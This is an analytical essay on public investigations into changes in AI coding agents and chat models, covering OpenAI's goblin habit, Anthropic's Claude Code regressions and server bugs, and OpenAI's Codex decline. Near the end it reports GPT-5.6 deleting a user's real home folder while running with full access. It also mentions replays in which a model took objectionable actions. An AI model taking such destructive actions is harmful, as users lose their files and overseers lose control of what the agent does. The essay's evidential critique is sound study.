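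The 78-fold gap is strong evidence against a general fashion for goblins, which would have affected every personality. It is weaker evidence that the Nerdy prompt was the cause, because users choose their own personality. People who pick "Nerdy" may ask about fantasy games more often, and answers about those games are likely to mention goblins under any prompt. Replaying the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Still, Nerdy users would have to be extremely different from other users to account for the whole gap.

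OpenAI thought the prompt was only part of the explanation, so it also looked for a cause in training. It had rewarded the model for responses that suited the Nerdy personality. The researchers used Codex to compare responses that contained the creature words with responses to the same training task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on the Nerdy reward.

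Because the responses compared were to the same task, differences between tasks can't explain the higher scores. Chance is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets or reward signals it examined. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour. A reward signal equally likely to go either way in each dataset would do at least that well about 1.3% of the time, but among 50 such signals there would be about an even chance of finding one that did. The risk of a chance result matters less here because OpenAI already had reason to suspect personality training from the traffic data.

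The reward may also have favoured playful writing in general, with mentions of goblins as a side effect. Training would have encouraged them either way, but replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

### How the habit spread

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with it. The researchers therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from Nerdy responses to the rest.

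Another cause that acted on all responses at once could have produced the same pattern. If some other part of training had tripled the use of creature words everywhere, the rates with and without the prompt would also have risen in proportion. OpenAI describes a plausible route for the transfer, in which developers reuse a model's own responses as examples for later models to imitate. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

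OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the creatures became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. A drop was predictable from the traffic figures, since mentions would fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate. In the behaviour-rate identity, the retirement removed one kind of context and left the model's policy unchanged, so it doesn't test how the reward had affected that policy.

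GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. This rules out the Nerdy prompt as the only cause. The increase fits OpenAI's explanation, since GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the reward, but it would also fit any other source of goblins in the training data.

The Nerdy reward probably contributed to the habit, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the personality's training "the culprit". OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the reward to find out how much the reward contributed, and it reports no such experiment. In later training it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so a decline in the habit in later models won't show which step mattered.

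As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that tells GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. It also published a command that deletes this instruction. Anyone can run the same tasks with and without the instruction to measure the model's remaining habit of mentioning creatures, but only OpenAI can examine the rewards behind that habit.

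### Three changes that looked like a worse model

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the harness:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those who kept the default |
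| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| System-prompt limit on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Those using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Because these changes affected different people at different times, the complaints suggested a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its standard tests reproduced the problems.

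The API was unaffected, which narrowed the search. Developers who call Claude through the API use the same models with their own harnesses, so their results should also have deteriorated if Anthropic had damaged the model or the software that runs it. API customers therefore served as a kind of control group, and the remaining possible causes were in Claude Code and two related products.

Anthropic says it could confirm this immediately but doesn't explain how. The tests that missed the faults in Claude Code might also have missed a small fault in the models. The later discovery of specific errors in the harness makes the explanation more credible, but it doesn't show that those errors caused all the complaints.

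The dates allow a further check. None of the three changes was active between 11 and 15 April for users who had installed the fixes, so their complaints should have dropped for a few days and risen again on the 16th. Anthropic doesn't publish daily complaint rates. Even a clear drop would need to be interpreted with some caution, because people may take a while to notice an improvement.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the lower effort setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company explained the change in a message inside the product, and users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Some may have been judging it more critically because of the message, but the tests are evidence that the setting itself had an effect.

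### Why staff couldn't reproduce the bug

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

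This mechanism explains the forgetfulness and odd tool choices that users described. It also explains why usage limits were running out too quickly, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. Each deletion changed the start of the context, so Anthropic's servers couldn't reuse their stored work from the previous turn. If the model had only become less capable, that wouldn't have affected usage limits so directly.

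Two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a message-queue experiment that ran only inside Anthropic. The other was a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Failing to reproduce a bug is informative only if the test would probably have caught the bug had it existed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a bug exists. If the test would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 9%. If other changes hide the bug and the test would catch it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 47%.

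Anthropic calls the idle sessions a corner case and doesn't publish the share of users who had the problem. Some people use such sessions routinely. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who commented on Anthropic's account, had 11 open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in recent ones. The bug could therefore be rare across all sessions but affect some users almost every day.

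### Removing lines from the system prompt

Anthropic tried to make Opus 4.7 less wordy by instructing it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the instruction for several weeks, found no decline on its chosen evaluations and released it with the model.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. This is an ablation, a context edit applied to an instruction. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

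The published result is hard to interpret without the number of tasks. In a hypothetical evaluation with 500 tasks and a 70% success rate, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. A three-point drop could easily be chance, and detecting one reliably would take about 3,700 tasks per prompt, or fewer if both prompts were run on the same tasks. The engineers also looked at several evaluations, which makes it more likely that one would show a drop by chance, but they found the drop in two models, which makes chance a less plausible explanation.

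Withdrawing the line was still reasonable, because removing it had little downside and the instruction might have been harmful. Explaining the drop would take more work. Anthropic says that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it might do less damage in another prompt. The line also contained two limits. Perhaps the 25-word limit stopped the model from planning between tool calls, while the 100-word limit only shortened its final summaries. Testing each limit separately would show which one mattered.

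This instruction was live for only four days in April, so it can't explain anything users noticed in March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who reported that similar instructions remained after the withdrawal and that a workaround improved the results. The workaround targeted five problems, including a failure to reread source material, so its success is weak evidence about the length limit, although InfoQ takes it as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

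### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code was no longer reliable for complex engineering. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she based her complaint on more than 6,800 coding sessions. Ben Vanik posted a full write-up, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), with the same totals. Claude wrote it from Vanik's logs, which appear to come from one heavy user's work on four projects.

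The analysis covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. It reports a clear change in how the agent worked:

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in the audit, but considers the symptoms a close match for the three harness changes. The dates match poorly, however, because weekly reads per edit fell from 6.3 in early February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, about two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The bug and the length limit came even later, so none of the three changes can have caused the largest part of the decline.

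Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and the write-up doesn't separate sessions by model. If the early sessions used an older model, some of the difference the audit found between early and later sessions may come from the change of model.

The user's work changed as well. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,400 in the second, a rise from roughly 80 a day to more than 600. In early March the user also went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job, made 26% of March's requests. If a subagent reads the files and the main agent edits them, counting from each agent's history separately will wrongly show edits made without a read.

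Some of the records must also be missing. The write-up lists 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 API requests for February, and every prompt needs at least one request. Its claim that requests rose 80-fold in March is therefore unreliable. The write-up attributes part of the rise to the larger number of projects and agents, but its estimates of how much came from worse performance use the same incomplete baseline.

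One script catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and forces the agent to keep working. It recorded 173 violations after 8 March and none before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after a specific incident. If the script wasn't running before 8 March, it couldn't have recorded any violations then. Searching all the old transcripts for the same phrases would give a fair comparison.

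The audit also uses the length of an encrypted signature in the logs to estimate how much the model reasoned. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, found that his session logs contained this signature but no reasoning text. In Vanik's older logs, which contain both, the signature's length correlated at 0.97 with the length of the text. From this, the audit estimates that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

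This is a clever use of incomplete data, but it assumes that the relationship stayed the same after the text disappeared in March. The visible text may not have been complete either, since the API returns only a summary of the reasoning for Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. When Anthropic lowered the default effort, the estimates barely changed, going from about 560 characters in early March to about 600 after the 12th. The user may have chosen a different setting, or the method may be too crude to detect the change.

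### Telling a harness change from a model change

Session logs could have separated the two explanations better than this audit did. Anthropic publishes release notes for each version of Claude Code. If the session files record the version, model and effort setting, an analyst can compare same-day sessions that used the same model but different versions of Claude Code. A difference in behaviour would suggest that the harness was the cause, unless people who update early do different work.

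A stronger test is to reinstall an old version of Claude Code and repeat the same tasks with the current model. If the agent reads files carefully again, the newer harness is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the cause could be the model, the servers or a setting that Anthropic controls remotely.

The deletion bug should have made the agent more forgetful after breaks of over an hour but not after shorter ones. Vanik's logs run until 1 April, so they include the bug's first week. Comparing turns before and after breaks of over an hour could have exposed the bug, although nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to choose one hour as the threshold.

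The session file alone might have been misleading. Claude Code instructed the API to discard the earlier reasoning, so the file on the user's computer could still contain material that the model never received. A tool that recorded outgoing requests would have shown this instruction on every turn. Vanik used a similar tool, but the check he reports was of the API's responses.

Sometimes a single field in a log is enough to explain an incident. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a Codex user describes turning on detailed logs after the agent became slower. The log entry for a completed response listed GPT-5.2 as the model. But a correct model name in the log doesn't rule out a server fault, because a company can damage a model's output without changing the model.

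### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude in August 2025, all in the software and hardware configuration used to serve the models.

From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

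The 30% figure is higher than the 0.8% partly because the problem grew and partly because it counts users rather than requests, and someone who sends many requests has many chances to reach a wrong server. After one message went to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were also likely to go there, so some people had a persistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced an error that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. An unusual symptom like this is easier to trace than a general decline in quality, because few other faults would cause it.

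The remaining bug affected how the software draws Claude's next token from the likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the likely tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token.

An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added the workaround. In August 2025, the engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the faulty method that had been there all along. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on the number of requests in a batch, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then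 succeed.

The evidence for this bug varies by model. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, the company relied on user reports consistent with it. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. If complaints about Sonnet 4 then stopped, the reversal might not be what stopped them, because Anthropic had fixed the other two bugs at around the same time.

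Anthropic expanded its public explanation over several weeks. In a status update quoted by Willison, the company attributed 56.5 hours of poor responses from Opus 4.1 to a software rollout, since reversed. Willison also noted that by 9 September it had identified a separate bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The early explanation was correct for Opus 4.1, but other users still had problems with different causes.

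Anthropic's standard evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. That the evaluations missed the decline is a reason to be cautious about the company's quick confirmation in 2026 that the API was healthy. Anthropic had since promised more sensitive tests, but it doesn't say whether the confirmation relied on them.

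### A search that found no main cause

Some investigations do not find one main cause. In autumn 2025, after users complained that its coding agent was getting worse, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to test possible explanations one by one. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team report that they found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

Investigators found several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, both in tests and in a statistical model of how many users stayed each hour. A bug in the software that restricted the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer, but affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In rare cases, the agent deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could cause damage if someone interrupted the agent halfway.

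When a conversation nearly fills the context, Codex replaces it with a summary. In tests, performance fell with each summary in a session. The share of sessions that used summaries was growing, and this shift in the context mix could cause a gradual decline in performance without any change in the model.

The Codex team also rejected several explanations. It reran evaluations with two months of prompt changes and concluded that the changes hadn't contributed. That conclusion is only as reliable as the evaluations. Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a drop, so a clean result on a few tests is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

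To make future comparisons easier, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on for certain people. This addresses the problem Anthropic later had with its deletion bug, when staff were testing a different product from the one customers used.

### When GPT-5.6 deleted people's files

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex (quoted in Willison, July 2026). Investigators had examined a handful of reports. In the most common case, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox (a restricted area that protects the rest of the computer) or automatic review of its actions. The model then tried to redefine HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files, to point to a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the user's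 real home folder.

An explanation of the damage has to include both the model's mistake and the settings that gave it full access. A sandbox should have contained the mistake, and a model that didn't make it would have done no damage even with full access. Fixing either the model or the settings should therefore prevent most of the harm.

The reports don't show how often GPT-5.6 makes this mistake, because investigators started from cases where files had disappeared. Many similar mistakes would have gone unreported because a sandbox prevented the loss of files. The pattern is at least consistent with OpenAI's replay of internal coding sessions, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5.

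### What outsiders can check, and how common the causes are

Outsiders can't check the main evidence in the goblin investigation, because OpenAI hasn't published the reward scores or the training data. They also can't check Anthropic's April account of its internal tests, including the 3% drop and the claim that the models were unaffected. Someone with an old copy of Claude Code could still look for the deletion bug in its requests. Outsiders can partly check the 2025 postmortem, because Anthropic showed short programs that reproduce the numerical faults, but running them doesn't show how many complaints the faults caused.

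Intentions are even harder to verify. Anthropic says it deleted old reasoning to make resumed sessions faster and cheaper for users. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that the company mainly wanted to cut its own costs. The bug would have affected the agent the same way in either case, so tracing it doesn't show what the company's motive was.

A well-supported case report can establish that a mechanism operated once, but even taken together, these reports don't show how often such mechanisms operate. Most of the causes they identify lie outside the model, which may only be because those causes are easier to find. Engineers can trace a harness change to a date and an author and reverse it within hours, whereas testing whether a suspected reward caused the behaviour may require training another model.

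Suppose a company's products change noticeably 100 times in a year, 50 times because of training and 50 times because of the harness. If investigators find the cause of 80% of the harness changes and 20% of the training changes, they explain 40 harness changes and 10 training changes. Anyone who read all 50 reports would conclude that the harness was responsible four times out of five. To estimate the true share, the company would have to investigate a random sample of changes and publish the cases it couldn't explain.
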